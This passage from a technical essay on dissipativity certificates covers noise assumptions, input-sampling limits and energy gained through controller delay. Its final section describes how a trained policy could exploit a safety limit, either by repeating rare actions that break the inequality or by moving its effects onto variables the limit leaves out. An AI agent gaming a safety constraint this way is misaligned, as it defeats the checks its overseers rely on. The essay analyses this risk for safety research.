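| Linear model fitted to the data | 5.20, no guarantee |
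| Data certificate, assumed noise 0.0077 or less | No bound |
| Data certificate, assumed noise 0.008 | At most 7.92 |
| Data certificate, assumed noise 0.0115 or more | No bound |

The assumed noise limit has a narrow useful range. If it is too low, no linear system fits the recording, and if it is too high, the set of possible systems is too large. Finding systems that fit the recording doesn't show that a limit of 0.008 is high enough, so the certificate depends on an assumption that the experiment can't confirm. The method also treats the tanks as linear, which is only approximately true near one pair of water levels.

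Some methods check the inequality only over a fixed number of steps, and van Waarde and colleagues warn that this doesn't generally imply dissipativity. For example, if the wall is two degrees too warm for five hours, the total squared deviation in the flat is only about a twentieth of the total squared input. That would suggest a γ of 0.22, but the estimate approaches 1 if the heating continues.

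According to *Control-Oriented System Identification*, methods based on sets of possible models extend directly to polynomial systems, but for general nonlinear systems they lead to optimisation problems that are hard to solve reliably. *Technical Report for Dissipativity Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (2025) has the weaker goal of learning an inequality that holds approximately on new trajectories.

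Another approach is to test enough inputs to come close to every possible one. *Issues with Input-Space Representation in Nonlinear Data-Based Dissipativity Estimation* (LoCicero, Penne and Bridgeman, 2024) shows how quickly this becomes impractical. If every input is a mixture of b basic signals, one standard method needs (ρb)^b experiments, where ρ sets how finely the test inputs are spaced. With ρ = 10, four basic signals require 2.56 million experiments and ten require 10²⁰. Published examples use at most five basic signals.

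With so few basic signals, even unlimited data can give a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a system has a true gain of 1.25, which it reaches only for slow inputs. With four smooth basic signals lasting one second each, the estimated upper limit settles at 0.71 no matter how many mixtures are tried. An engineer who tested an agent's environment only with brief actions could similarly underestimate the effect of sustained ones.

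LoCicero and colleagues recommend choosing the inputs at random. The number of experiments then doesn't depend on the number of basic signals, so the tests can include a hundred of them. But the guarantee becomes statistical, bounding the chance that a new input drawn from the same distribution will violate the inequality. We can infer little from it about a trained policy, because such a policy does not choose its actions at random.

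### Sampling and delay

A continuous-time proof assumes the controller responds at every instant. Real controllers read their sensors at intervals and hold each command until the next reading, which can create energy.

Suppose a robot imitates a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. A person pushes its hand in by five centimetres and lets it come back. A real spring would store 1.25 joules and return 1.25 joules. Now suppose the controller updates the force only once per centimetre of movement:

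- On the way in, the force is always slightly out of date and therefore too weak. The held forces are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 newtons, so the robot absorbs 100 × 0.01 = 1 joule.
- On the way out, the force is too strong. The held forces are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 newtons, so the robot delivers 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 joules.

Each cycle adds half a joule that the continuous controller would not have supplied. If the sensor readings arrive one interval late, the robot absorbs 0.6 joules and delivers 1.8, so the surplus rises to 1.2 joules. Repeated cycles can shake an object harder and harder, even though the proof for the continuous controller is correct.

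Updating the controller ten times as often cuts the surplus from 0.5 joules to 0.05. Friction can also absorb the surplus. At one metre per second, with the example's controller updating every hundredth of a second, five newtons of friction is just enough to remove the full half joule. An energy tank that measures the motors' actual work would count the 1.5 joules the robot delivers on the way out, so its limit still holds.

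Simulated models have the same problem. Luong and Moon point out that a passive continuous-time system may not stay passive when converted into discrete steps, so they build their networks in discrete time. The simplest conversion, Euler's method, assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step. For a one-kilogram mass on a frictionless spring with a stiffness of one newton per metre, Euler's method with steps of a tenth of a second increases the energy by 1% per step, so the energy doubles in about seven seconds. Okamoto and Kojima prove dissipativity in continuous time but use Euler's method in their experiments, so even the guarantee for their model does not strictly cover its simulated predictions.

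### Optimising against the limit

The failures described so far could happen by accident, but training can make some of them more likely because it reinforces whatever earns reward. If one action in a thousand breaks the dissipation inequality, a policy that acts at random will rarely break it, but a trained policy may break it every time if those actions earn more reward.

A policy can also shift its effects outside the protected output e, as in the earlier stairwell example. Suppose it must get rid of ten units of waste heat, either through the neighbour's wall or into the stairwell, and the limit covers only the neighbour. If the limit allows four units through the wall, six go into the stairwell. Reducing the limit to two sends eight there, so a stricter certificate here increases the damage that it doesn't measure.

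A cap on total heating would cover both routes, but the policy couldn't finish its task if the cap were below ten units. A designer could also measure variables that the limit doesn't include and stop the policy if they start to drift.

The evidence for this failure is mostly theoretical. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns an incomplete objective, not an incomplete limit. The closest experiment in the certificate literature is the 2024 pendulum test, in which the certificate kept a policy from exploiting an incomplete reward. No one appears to have trained a capable policy under a dissipativity limit while leaving an important variable out of e. A simulation of the two flats and the stairwell would be an easy first test.
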